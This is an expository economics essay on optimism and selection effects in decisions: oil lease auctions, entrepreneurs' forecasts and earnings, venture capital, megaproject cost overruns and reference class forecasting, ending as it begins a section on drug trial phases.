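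Large companies increasingly moved into deep water, where tracts sold between 1980 and 2002 earned an average profit of $3.8 million, while shallow tracts lost an average of $1.6 million. The best deep-water tracts again went to neighbours. Between 1988 and 1992, neighbours won 93 percent of the deep-water tracts they bid on and made an average of $8.3 million on each.

### What made learning possible

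There is good evidence that most large companies allowed for the winner's curse by the 1960s, but little evidence that their bidding improved steadily. The 1987 study found that profits on tracts with many bidders, relative to profits on tracts with few, were lower in later sales than in earlier ones. The study suggests that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen high profits, and then bid too much in the late 1960s. If so, experience made their bidding worse for a time.

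Three features of these auctions let companies learn from their mistakes. There were hundreds of tracts, so a company could distinguish bad judgement from bad luck with a few dry wells. The government published the losing bids, so a company that had bid twice as much as its nearest rival found out on the day of the sale. Each tract eventually produced a measurable amount of oil and gas, or none, which the company could compare with its original estimate.

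Atlantic used the quickest of these signals. When it won nearly everything, it realized that it had overbid, long before its wells could have shown what the tracts were worth. It later checked its method by predicting how many leases it would win and how much it would spend. Such checks could not have revealed in time that the price forecast the companies shared in 1980 was wrong, because the evidence against it arrived only after they had paid.

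## What surveys and earnings records show about entrepreneurs

Researchers can ask founders of ordinary businesses what they expect to earn, or look up what they did earn, but they rarely have both for the same people. They have both for oil leases, because a company's bid shows roughly what it thought a tract was worth and production records later show whether it was right.

### What founders say about their chances

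Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, report a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Nearly two thirds had started their business and 30 percent had bought it. Almost half ran shops. Most had a lot to lose, since the median owner worked at least 60 hours a week and two thirds had invested $10,000 or more. Each owner gave the odds, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10, that their own business would succeed and that "any business like yours" would.

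| Odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| At least 5 in 10 | 95% | 78% |
| At least 7 in 10 | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Of the owners, 68 percent thought their own chances were better than those of similar businesses, and 5 percent thought they were worse. About a third of the owners who were certain of success gave similar businesses an even chance or less.

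The odds that owners gave had little to do with how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine characteristics that earlier studies had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital. Together these accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the odds. Any one owner could still have been right, since someone with plenty of capital and long experience in a trade should expect to do better than average. But if the owners had based their odds on such advantages, the well-prepared ones would have been clearly more confident than the rest.

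Earlier studies found that 34 to 50 percent of new businesses closed or changed hands within two years, and 50 to 71 percent within five. Comparing these figures with the owners' average estimate of their odds, 81 percent, unfairly makes the owners look wildly optimistic.

A business that closes or changes hands has not always failed. A founder who sells at a profit counts as an exit, and a merger or a new name can make a healthy business seem to disappear. The survey also didn't define "success", so someone who planned to run a café for three years and then retire could succeed and still count as an exit.

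The median owner had also already been in business for 12 months when the survey arrived. In one of the earlier studies, 34 percent of businesses had gone after two years and 50 percent after five, so a business that lasted two years had a 76 percent chance of lasting five. The chance for a one-year-old business would be between 50 and 76 percent. The owners' average estimate is still too high by this standard, but by much less than when it is compared with the raw exit rates.

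A harder problem is that the owners answered after committing themselves. Cooper and colleagues cite research on "post-decisional bolstering", the tendency to exaggerate an option's attractions after choosing it. A founder who had serious doubts before starting may have dismissed them by the time she was surveyed, so her answer is weak evidence of what she believed when she decided.

Even so, these answers are odd for people making a sensible gamble, who would know they will probably lose. A third of the owners saw no chance of losing at all. If these owners thought their venture was a long shot when they started, they no longer thought so within about a year.

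### Optimism before there is a business

To find out whether optimism leads people to start businesses, researchers have to measure optimism separately from the decision. In a 2007 study, Philipp Koellinger, Maria Minniti and Christian Schade used surveys from 18 countries. Chwolka and Raith report that, in this study, self-confidence strongly predicted a person's propensity to become an entrepreneur, and higher self-confidence went with lower chances of business survival. These results are suggestive, but confident people may have good reason to trust their skills. A single survey also can't show whether confidence led people into business or being in business made them confident.

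Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship*, dealt with the second problem by using the British Household Panel Survey, which began with about 12,000 people in 1991 and interviewed them again every year. Each year, people said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time. The next year, they said what had happened. The researchers scored "better" as 1, "same" as 0 and "worse" as −1, and subtracted the outcome from the forecast, so a person who expected to be better off and ended up worse off scored 2.

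Employees who later became self-employed overestimated their finances more than employees who never became self-employed, and they overestimated even more once they were working for themselves. Some of founders' optimism therefore exists before they start a business and some develops afterwards, which is a reason to distrust surveys that question only people already in business.

Bad luck could produce a similar result. Suppose an employee's career is going badly. Her finances keep falling short of reasonable forecasts, so she scores as an optimist, and she tries self-employment because her job pays so little. If this were the usual story, future founders would have worse outcomes than other employees, but no higher hopes. A later study of the same survey, by de Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019), in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, gives the averages while everyone was still an employee:

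| | Later self-employed | Never self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 618 | 7,367 |
| Average forecast | 0.324 | 0.287 |
| Average outcome | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Average overestimate | 0.169 | 0.127 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the founders' higher forecasts, since the two groups had nearly identical outcomes. Both groups were too optimistic, but the founders were more so.

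For founders, these forecasts are the closest equivalent to an oil company's estimates for tracts it never bid on. People made them about their finances in general, often years before starting a business, so overestimating a particular business idea can't explain them. This rules out selection on error as the source of the gap and points to dispositional optimism.

The gap is small, however. After the researchers adjusted for age, family, housing and other circumstances, future founders were about an eighth of a standard deviation more optimistic than other employees. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen future founder would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen other employee only about 54 percent of the time. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because a yearly question with three possible answers, asked over four or five years, measures temperament only roughly.

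Optimism also had a modest effect on entry. A person one standard deviation more optimistic was 1.3 percentage points more likely to become self-employed later. Only about 8 percent of the people in the comparison became self-employed, and de Meza and colleagues calculate that the extra optimism raised the chance by about a fifth. Having two self-employed parents raised the chance by 6.8 percentage points, and being a man raised it by 3.7.

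Optimism also needn't lead to bad decisions about whether to start a business. Dawson and colleagues point out that a person who overrates her job and her business idea by the same amount will make the same choice as a realist. Optimism pushes people into business only if they overrate the business more than the job. That seems likely, since an employee's salary is written in her contract, while a business owner has to guess next year's profits.

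### Optimistic founders earn less

de Meza and colleagues then checked how the 618 future founders did after they left their jobs. They measured optimism only from the years of employment, leaving out the last one before the switch, and allowed for past earnings, education, working hours and industry. Founders who were one standard deviation more optimistic earned £283 a month less, which is about a fifth of the average earnings of the self-employed. Founders with below-average optimism earned 32 percent more than those with above-average optimism.

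Among people who stayed employees, the same difference in optimism was associated with earning £48 more a month. The researchers attribute this to incomes recovering after bad luck, since an employee who has had a bad year scores as an optimist. The same effect should raise the later earnings of optimistic founders, so the true cost of their optimism may be more than £283.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost nothing to more than £560. A second calculation that combined founders and employees gave a more precise estimate of £239, with an interval from about £66 to £413.

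The most likely explanation is that optimists accept worse opportunities. Suppose everyone has a job that pays £20,000 a year, and business opportunities are equally likely to pay anything from £0 to £40,000. A realist takes any opportunity that pays more than £20,000, and earns £30,000 on average from those she takes. An optimist who overrates every opportunity by £5,000 takes any that pays more than £15,000, and averages £27,500. A pessimist who underrates every opportunity by £5,000 takes only those that pay more than £25,000, and averages £32,500.

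Pessimists who start businesses earn the most, but pessimists don't make the best decisions, because they also turn down businesses that would have paid more than their jobs. If we include the people who stayed in their jobs, realists average £25,000, and optimists and pessimists both average about £24,700. The earnings gap in the British data is therefore evidence that optimists start businesses they should have avoided, but not that pessimists choose better, because the data leave out the businesses that pessimists wrongly rejected.

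Optimists might instead pick equally good businesses and run them badly. If so, the researchers reason, realists should earn the most, because pessimists would also be acting on false beliefs. They found no sign of this, and earnings seemed to fall steadily from the most pessimistic founders to the most optimistic. But the estimate is so imprecise that realists could easily have a moderate advantage that the researchers didn't detect.

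Another possibility is that the optimism score partly measures impulsiveness. Married people who would later divorce were more optimistic about money than those who stayed married, and heavy smokers were more optimistic than non-smokers. LSE's *Self employment attracts people with an optimistic personality* takes these results as a sign that the score measures a lasting trait, and describes starting a business as one of several rash activities that optimists take up. But impulsiveness could also explain why people smoke, marry hastily or quit their jobs, and the study did not measure it separately.

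Founders with accurate beliefs can earn less, too. de Meza and colleagues cite a study by Hans Hvide and Georgios Panos in which people who were more willing to take financial risks were more likely to start businesses and earned less when they did. These people may judge the risks accurately and accept projects that others would find too risky. Low earnings among the keenest entrants are therefore weak evidence that they misjudged their prospects, unless there is also a record of their forecasts, as in the British panel.

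### Whether starting a business pays

Two well-known studies suggest that self-employment does not pay off on average, which a sensible gamble should do even if most people who take it lose. As de Meza and colleagues summarize them, Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that the median self-employed worker earned less than they would have as an employee, and Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen found in 2002 that returns on investment in private businesses did not compensate for the risk.

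The median is a poor measure of a gamble's value, because the median lottery ticket wins nothing however large the prizes are. On average, self-employed business owners in the British panel earned £1,382 a month and employees £1,734, although the owners worked about nine hours a week longer. Above the 90th percentile, however, the self-employed earned more. Earnings from self-employment therefore do look like a lottery, but in this survey the highest earnings weren't enough to bring the owners' average up to that of employees.

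Some of the shortfall may not be real, because self-employed people can hide income from the tax office and may hide it from interviewers too. But the survey recorded annual losses as zero, which makes the self-employed look slightly better off than they were. Many founders also want something besides money. According to de Meza and colleagues, Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley found that most businesses start small and stay small, and that the most common reason people give for starting one is autonomy. A person who knowingly gives up £300 a month to be her own boss has not made a mistake, but the forecast errors suggest that many founders don't know how much they are giving up.

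The result also depends on the type of business and the period. Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein found that owners of incorporated businesses earned more than they had as employees, and that only unincorporated owners earned less. Katya Kartashova repeated the analysis of private businesses with later data and found that their disappointing returns did not persist. The original comparison covered the 1990s, when the stock market did so unusually well that almost any other investment looked poor by comparison.

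Gustavo Manso made a more fundamental criticism in 2016. Comparing what founders and employees earn at one moment ignores founders' ability to quit. Suppose Priya earns £30,000 a year and has a business idea with a one in five chance of paying £60,000 a year. Otherwise it will pay £10,000. The average is £20,000, which is less than her salary, but after a year Priya will know whether the business has succeeded and can return to her old salary if it hasn't. Over ten years, her expected earnings are £344,000 if she tries the idea and £300,000 if she stays in her job. Trying it raises her expected earnings as long as the chance of success is above one in 16.

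This would explain high exit rates, low median earnings and poor first-year results without anyone being wrong. It is the explanation most favourable to founders, but it requires them to know that they will probably fail, which isn't what the owners in the 1985 survey said. It also requires them to stop when the results are bad. If Priya keeps a poor business going for four years before giving up, her expected total falls to £296,000, and she would have done better to keep her job.

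Some evidence suggests that people don't stop soon enough. Dawson and colleagues cite research by Thomas Åstebro and co-authors on independent inventors. These inventors had very negative expected returns and kept trying to sell their inventions even after credible advice to give up. They also scored higher than the general public on tests of optimistic attitudes. Dawson and colleagues caution that inventors may be an extreme group, and that they may have become optimistic only after committing themselves.

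### Do founders just know more than researchers do?

Chwolka and Raith argue that outsiders rarely know what a founder knew, and they support this with data that Gavin Cassar collected from a panel of 386 people who were preparing to start businesses. At their first interview, they gave themselves, on average, an 81 percent chance of having an operating business. Five years later, only 185 of them (48 percent) had one. Another 29 had opened and closed, 168 had given up before opening, and four were still preparing. Cassar concluded that they had been overoptimistic by 33 percentage points.

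Chwolka and Raith suggest that some people were far along in their preparations by the first interview and had already had good news, perhaps from a market test, while those who had bad news had dropped out and never joined the panel. Of the 214 people who went on to open a business, 86 percent were still operating after five years, so an expectation of 81 percent would have been slightly cautious for someone who knew she had passed the test.

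This explanation doesn't work for the panel as a whole, because private information can help people predict whether they will succeed but doesn't increase the number who do. If half of the group knew they had a 90 percent chance and the other half knew they had a 6 percent chance, the average would still be 48 percent. If everyone had received good news by the first interview, about 86 percent of the panel should have ended up with a business. Chance could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but not one of 33.

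The founders may still not have been overoptimistic. They may have taken the question to be about their chances if they opened, in which case 81 percent was about right. Or an economic downturn may have hit them all at once, like the fall in oil prices after 1980. But Dawson and colleagues report that Cassar also found the least realistic forecasts among people who had made formal plans. If better information explained the founders' confidence, planning should have made their forecasts more accurate.

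The same panel gives little evidence that overoptimism leads to many costly failures. Most of those whose expectations proved wrong gave up before opening, as someone sensibly testing an idea would. Only 29 opened a business and then closed it. That count may be too low because, as Chwolka and Raith note, people who stay in a panel for five years may be more successful than those who drop out.

They also argue that overconfidence can reduce entry as easily as increase it. Suppose a business will either gain or lose exactly £100,000 once it opens, and its founder can first run a market test. The test is right 70 percent of the time, but she believes it is right 90 percent of the time.

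In an easy market, where 80 percent of businesses succeed, a bad test result should lower an entrepreneur's estimate of her chance of success to 63 percent, and she should still open. An entrepreneur who trusts the test too much lowers it to 31 percent and stays out. In a hard market, where 20 percent succeed, a good result should raise her estimate to only 37 percent, but she raises it to 69 percent and opens. Where half of businesses succeed, she would follow the test even if she trusted it the right amount, so her overconfidence doesn't change her decision.

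The reasoning is correct, and it implies that this kind of overconfidence causes mistaken entry mainly where success is rare. But this is an error about how reliable one's evidence is, which is close to overprecision. The optimists in the British panel made a different error. They expected good results in general, and they did start more businesses. So overconfidence about evidence has an ambiguous effect on entry, while general optimism has a modest positive effect. Chwolka and Raith acknowledge that nobody can test their propositions on real founders, because new founders usually have no record of predictions that would show how good their judgement is.

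The claim that overconfidence does not define founders is better supported. The British founders differed so little in optimism from other employees that a person's optimism score would barely help predict whether they would start a business.

### Founders with venture capital

Most of this evidence comes from shops, small service firms and self-employed people in general. Founders of technology firms face different odds and rewards. Cooper and colleagues mention that high-technology firms seemed much more likely to survive than other new businesses, so the exit rates of shops are a poor guide to those of technology firms.

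Chwolka and Raith cite a 2010 study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward of firms backed by venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies. Hall and Woodward assessed the ventures' expected utility as negative, meaning that such a risky payoff was worth less to a founder than not starting the firm. Such a venture can still be a good investment for the fund.

Suppose a venture costs a founder and a fund $1 million each, and has a one in 50 chance of paying each of them $100 million. Each would gain $1 million on average. A fund that backs 100 such ventures has only a 13 percent chance that they all fail, while the founder, with one venture, has a 98 percent chance of losing her money. She may go ahead because she overrates her odds, values the work, or likes long shots. De Meza and colleagues mention experimental evidence that people like long shots, and suggest that very large prizes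 may attract people because they are the easiest to notice.

It is hard to say whether founders who raise venture capital are more or less optimistic than other founders. Optimists should prefer to borrow, because selling shares means giving up part of a success they consider almost certain. De Meza and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that predicts this preference and a later one that tested it. If the preference is strong, many of the most optimistic founders will never sell shares to a fund. But founders have to persuade investors, and the biologist Robert Trivers has argued that people deceive others best when they have first deceived themselves. Investors who respond to sincere confidence would then tend to pick the founders who most overrate their own companies, unless those investors have learned to discount what founders tell them.

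## Cost overruns in megaprojects: bias, deception or selection

A city that wants a new metro usually needs some national funding, so it has reasons to sound confident, like a founder seeking investors. Public projects leave better records than start-ups, because officials usually have a cost estimate when they approve a project, and the accounts later show what it cost. Most researchers agree that approved projects tend to cost more than estimated, but they disagree about why.

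### The record

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998. In inflation-adjusted terms, 86 percent of the projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

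They measured each overrun against the estimate that decision-makers had when deciding to build. If they could not find that estimate, they used the closest one available, which was usually later and therefore probably more accurate.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, used the same starting point for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. They also compared forecast benefits, such as the number of passengers, with the benefits in the first year of operation. A preprint of *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) gives these averages:

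| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Actual cost as share of estimate | Projects with benefit data | Actual benefits as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 196% | 84 | 89% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 141% | 4 | 42% |
| Rail | 264 | 140% | 74 | 66% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 136% | 23 | 81% |
| Power plants | 100 | 136% | 23 | 94% |
| Buildings | 24 | 136% | 20 | 99% |
| Bridges | 49 | 132% | 26 | 96% |
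| Roads | 869 | 124% | 532 | 96% |
| All | 1,603 | 139% | 786 | 94% |

The published article's text gives the average overrun for dams as 85 percent, but only the figure in the table is consistent with the overall average of 139 percent.

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 percent. Dividing the averages in the table gives an overestimate of 112 percent for rail but only 29 percent for roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data.

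Only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits. According to *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), these projects cost on average 53 percent more than estimated, and their benefits were 11 percent lower than estimated. At those averages, a project that promised $2 of benefits for every dollar spent would deliver about $1.16.

Flyvbjerg and Bester also checked whether a few great successes made up for the disappointments, as they might with start-ups. In about a fifth of the projects, higher benefits compensated for the overrun. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45 percent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 percent higher than forecast. These successes did not make up for the shortfalls in the other four fifths. This counts against the idea that the forecasts describe sensible gambles, although a project can fall short of its forecast and still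 be worth building.

The researchers included every project with usable data, so the sample isn't random. They think it understates cost overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to hide theirs. But auditors may look hardest at projects that have gone wrong, which would make the sample overstate overruns.

### The case for deception

In their 2002 article, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that if honest technical errors were to blame, estimates would be too high about as often as too low and would improve as methods did. Their data showed neither pattern. Optimism could explain why the estimates were too low, but they found it hard to believe that a whole profession had failed to learn from its mistakes for 70 years. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, or lying, although they did not claim to have proved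 it.

The evidence that estimates never improved is weaker than it sounds. Only 111 of the projects had a recorded decision date, and the test found no significant trend among them (p = 0.22). Overruns vary so much between projects that the test could have missed a modest improvement.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of intent. The planning researcher Martin Wachs spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects. In case after case, they told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts to please an elected official. In *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, 2007), a British interviewee describes approval as a test that a project has to pass only once: "You are in, when you are in."

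These interviews show that some people knowingly submit false figures, but not how many do. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Courts have established intent in a few cases. For example, Flyvbjerg and Bester mention executives who pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina.

Some planners defend low estimates as a way to save public money, because a generous budget encourages contractors to spend it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in 2002 that a project with a falsely low price can displace a better one, which wastes far more money.

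The people who prepare an estimate often work for someone who will not pay the whole bill. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2009) describe a local government that wants a tunnel and asks the state for the money. The local government knows the most about the costs, competes with other applicants for funds, and may face an election before construction starts. In 1959, the premier of New South Wales started building the Sydney Opera House before the drawings were finished and told his staff to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this".

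When projects are otherwise alike, the one with the most underestimated cost gets built, which Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest". Suppose two cities each propose a rail line that would cost $1.5 billion, and the lines would be equally useful. One city estimates its cost at $1.4 billion and the other at $1 billion. The government funds the second line, which then runs 50 percent over its estimate.

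This would happen even if the second city had made an honest mistake, so Flyvbjerg's explanation of which projects get approved doesn't depend on why he thinks the estimates are wrong.

### Optimism when there is nobody to deceive

By 2021, Flyvbjerg emphasized optimism more. He and Bester describe advising the head of a company whose high-speed rail line had gone over budget. The executive blamed delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. They told him that these problems occur on most such projects, so the underlying cause was his optimism in not planning for them, unless he had deliberately misled people.

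Planners can be too optimistic without trying to deceive anyone. The 2009 article cites experiments in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. Seventy percent finished late, and the students took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted. They had no funder to mislead, and nobody had chosen their theses because of the promised finishing dates, so deception and selection are unlikely explanations.

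Private companies also underestimate the cost of projects they fund themselves. The RAND Corporation studied 44 chemical plants that used new processes, owned by firms such as 3M and DuPont. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and about half were still producing less than 75 percent of their planned output a year after opening. The companies had no taxpayers to mislead, but managers may have misled their boards, and the boards may have approved the plants that looked cheapest.

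### How honest estimates lead to overruns

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, argue that honest errors need not average out to zero among the projects that get built. Suppose ten roads would each cost $100 million. Engineers estimate five of them at $80 million and five at $120 million, so the ten estimates are right on average. The government builds the five that look cheapest, and every one of them runs over by 25 percent. Nobody finds out that the other five estimates were too high, because nobody builds those roads.

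Eliasson and Fosgerau's model applies the optimizer's curse to public works. In it, estimates are right on average across all candidate projects, but approved projects tend to do worse than estimated, because an error that makes a project look better also makes it more likely to be approved.

Selection can cause overruns even if the cost estimate only partly influences the decision to build. Even when a project has no obvious rivals, officials have usually already rejected other ideas that looked too expensive. For the largest projects, a traffic forecast alone can cost several hundred thousand euros, so officials commission one only for ideas that already look promising.

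In this model, if officials respond to disappointing results by demanding a higher estimated payoff, the projects they approve will fall further short of their estimates, because a project then needs a larger error in its favor to pass. But those projects will also be better on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore reject Flyvbjerg's claim that unreliable estimates make cost-benefit analysis useless.

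To see how large the effect could be, they used 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects ran over budget by about 15 percent on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when it was 50 percent.

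Stronger competition made the overruns larger. The average overrun was almost 40 percent with ten times as many candidates, errors of 40 percent and only one project in ten selected. A survey of 21 studies had found average overruns between 0 and 50 percent, so Eliasson and Fosgerau conclude that selection alone could produce overruns as large as those seen in practice.

How much of the overruns selection can explain depends on how inaccurate the estimates are, and the 2002 data allow a rough check. Actual costs averaged 128 percent of the estimates, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, or about 30 percent of the average. In the main simulation, errors of that size produced an overrun of 15 percent, about half of the 28 percent in the data. For rail, costs varied slightly less around a much higher average, so selection would explain no more than about a third of the 45 percent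 overrun. It could explain more if governments reject a larger share of projects than were rejected in the simulation.

Errors in traffic forecasts also fit the selection explanation only in part. If high forecasts help projects win approval, both railways and roads should attract less traffic than predicted. Flyvbjerg reports that 25 rail projects carried on average 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast, but 183 road projects carried 9.5 percent more vehicles. Perhaps forecasts had little influence on which roads were built, or forecasts for proposed roads were generally too low.

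Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl suggested that road planners have less reason to lie than rail planners, because many American states receive road money by formula while rail projects compete for funding. But competition also strengthens selection, so the difference in overruns between rail and roads could come from either deception or selection.

Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they do not deny that planners sometimes lie. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that their data may contain selection bias even if the original estimates were honest. They still conclude that the main problem is bias rather than error, although data on projects that were never built could change that conclusion.

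### Projects that are hard to cancel

The model assumes that a project is approved once, but real projects need approval several times. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national investment plan to completion. The government is supposed to make three decisions on a project before construction starts, and it can drop the project at any of them.

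Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average between when a project entered the plan and when it was ready to start, and by only 7 percent after that. In a partly overlapping group of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were 4 percent above the estimate at the last decision, and the median was 1 percent above. Eliasson adjusted all these figures for rising construction prices.

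Most projects' costs rose by much less than the 60 percent average. Half rose by 20 percent or less, and a few very large increases pulled up the average. The early estimates were close to the most common outcome. Suppose four out of five projects cost $100 million and the fifth costs $300 million. An engineer who always gives the most likely cost will say $100 million, but the average cost is $140 million. Such estimates are too low on average even if the engineer is neither lying nor unusually hopeful.

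Sweden rarely cancels projects when their costs rise. A revision of the plan usually drops fewer than five projects and often none. Voters resent losing a road they thought they had been promised, and builders may already have planned housing around it. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation a project needs can also demand expensive extras, because they know the government is unlikely to cancel it.

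So in practice the government chooses projects when they enter the plan, using the earliest and least reliable estimates. If selection causes overruns, costs should exceed those estimates but not exceed the final ones by much, because almost every project passes the last decision. The Swedish figures fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that estimates improve once engineers have tested the soil and settled the design.

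The accurate late estimates are evidence against the idea that planners are always optimistic, though planners may still be optimistic earlier on, when there is more to guess. Eliasson also sees little reason for the Swedish Transport Administration to lie about costs, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. Local supporters do have a reason, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly.

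### Which estimate counts

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate researchers start from. At the average Swedish rates of increase, a project estimated at 100 million kronor when it enters the plan will be estimated at almost 160 million when it is ready to start, and will end up costing about 170 million. The overrun is 70 percent if measured from the first estimate and 7 percent if measured from the second. This difference is probably one reason published averages vary so much. Eliasson cites one study that found an average of 8 percent for Norwegian roads and another that found 135 percent for roads funded by American development aid.

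Both sides mostly agree in principle that overruns should be measured from the estimate used for the decision to build, but they can be hard to measure because it is often unclear when that decision became final. In Sweden, the formal decision comes just before construction, though the real one may come years earlier. A researcher who uses the formal date will find almost no overrun, even though projects there regularly cost far more than originally estimated.

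Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object to using early estimates as the baseline for another reason. As Eliasson summarizes their 2018 article, planners intentionally change projects during design, so a different final cost isn't surprising. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl had answered a similar objection in 2002. Los Angeles improved the crossings, streets and fences along its Blue Line after approving it, and critics said the finished line was a different, safer project. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that promoters often leave out safety work they know they will have to add later, to make the project look cheaper. They also argued that taxpayers are entitled to know how uncertain a budget is, whatever the reason for the later increase.

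The dispute became bitter. Ahiaga-Dagbui and other researchers wrote in 2017 that methodological weaknesses in much of the literature had prevented agreement about the causes of overruns. Flyvbjerg and Bester say that some studies, which they do not name, combine incompatible starting points and leave out extreme overruns without good reason. They call the result "junk science" and exclude data from these studies. For details, they cite two articles by Flyvbjerg and co-authors, including *On De-bunking "Fake News" in the Post-Truth Era* (2019).

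To settle the question, researchers would have to divide each overrun into the cost of later additions and the increased cost of the original design. Eliasson found that Swedish planning documents at best list what planners added or removed, and rarely give the cost of each change. Even a complete list would not show whether a planner thought of a safety fence late or left it out at first on purpose.

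### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's main remedy is reference class forecasting, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A planner looks up how far finished projects of the same type exceeded their cost estimates and raises the new estimate accordingly. Britain and Denmark require the method for some public projects.

Suppose engineers estimate that a rail line will cost $1 billion. In the 2002 data, rail projects ran over by an average of 44.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points. Raising the estimate by the average gives a budget of about $1.45 billion. If overruns follow a bell curve, the line has about an even chance of staying within that budget. A government that wants an 80 percent chance must raise the estimate by 77 percent (the average plus 0.84 standard deviations), to $1.77 billion. For a road with the same initial estimate, the two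 budgets would be $1.20 billion and $1.46 billion.

These adjustments can change the choice between different types of project. Suppose the rail line is expected to produce benefits worth $1.8 billion and the road $1.6 billion. The rail line looks better at the original cost estimates, but if we raise each cost by the average overrun for its type, the rail line returns $1.24 for every dollar spent and the road $1.33. Lowering the forecast of rail passengers in line with past shortfalls would widen the road's lead.

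But if a government is choosing only among rail lines, raising every estimate by 45 percent leaves their order unchanged. Eliasson argues that the method therefore makes budgets more accurate but doesn't ensure that governments choose the right projects. It also raises a suspiciously low estimate by the same percentage as any other, whereas shrinking each estimate toward the typical cost per mile would raise those with the lowest cost per mile the most.

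Some evidence suggests that the method works. Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park, which found that overruns in Britain fell after the government introduced the method. Flyvbjerg helped to develop it, so tests by other researchers carry more weight than his own endorsement. He and Bester list eight publications as independent confirmation, although the title of one suggests that it is about geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They quote another, by Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke, as finding that the method "performs best, for both cost and time forecasting".

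Overruns can fall without forecasts improving. A government can eliminate most overruns by approving very large budgets, and project managers may then spend them. Eliasson reports that Swedish managers often treat the estimate as an amount they may spend, with little reason to look for savings below it. A better test is whether the method also reduces the gap between each project's estimate and its actual cost.

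Norway had outside experts check initial cost estimates, and a 2015 study by James Odeck and others found that this greatly reduced overruns. Outside experts can catch honest mistakes and also make lying riskier, so the improvement doesn't show whether mistakes or lies had been more common.

Eliasson favours investigating more projects than the government can afford to build, and cancelling those that turn out to be poor value. This would help whether errors in the early estimates came from optimism, dishonesty or bad luck. Planning would cost more, and politicians would have to make clear that including a project in the plan is not a promise to build it.

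### What an overrun says about the people who went ahead

An oil company that overpays for a tract loses its own money, so a high bid is reasonable evidence that it expected the tract to be valuable. A mayor who promotes a metro may get the credit while national taxpayers cover much of the overrun. She might support the project even if she privately expected it to cost twice the published figure, so her decision to go ahead is much weaker evidence of what she believed.

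Investors in the Channel Tunnel risked their own money. In 1987, the company behind it told them that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. The share price more than tripled before the overruns became known, then fell by two thirds, and later by another two thirds when the revenue forecasts also proved too high. People who doubted the forecasts did not have to buy shares, so the buyers were probably more optimistic than the public, though many may just have trusted a misleading prospectus.

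Evidence on rejected projects is also missing. Researchers can compare a losing bid for an oil tract with what the winner finds there, but a rejected tunnel is not built, so its true cost remains unknown. They therefore cannot tell whether the estimates for rejected tunnels were also too low, which would point to dispositional optimism, or too high, which would point to selection on error.

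## Which drugs are advanced, and by whom

A drug company tests the same drug several times, on more patients each time, whereas a government builds a tunnel only once. Researchers can therefore compare the result that persuaded a company to continue with a later, more reliable one. They can also compare companies that have many drugs to choose from with companies that have only one.

### Three trials and three decisions

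The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires three phases of trials before a company can apply to sell a drug. Phase I mainly tests safety, typically on fewer than 30 people, who are healthy volunteers for most diseases but patients for cancer. Phase II tests whether the drug works, on up to a few hundred patients. Phase III repeats that test on as many as several thousand. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next one. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in 2000 dollars.

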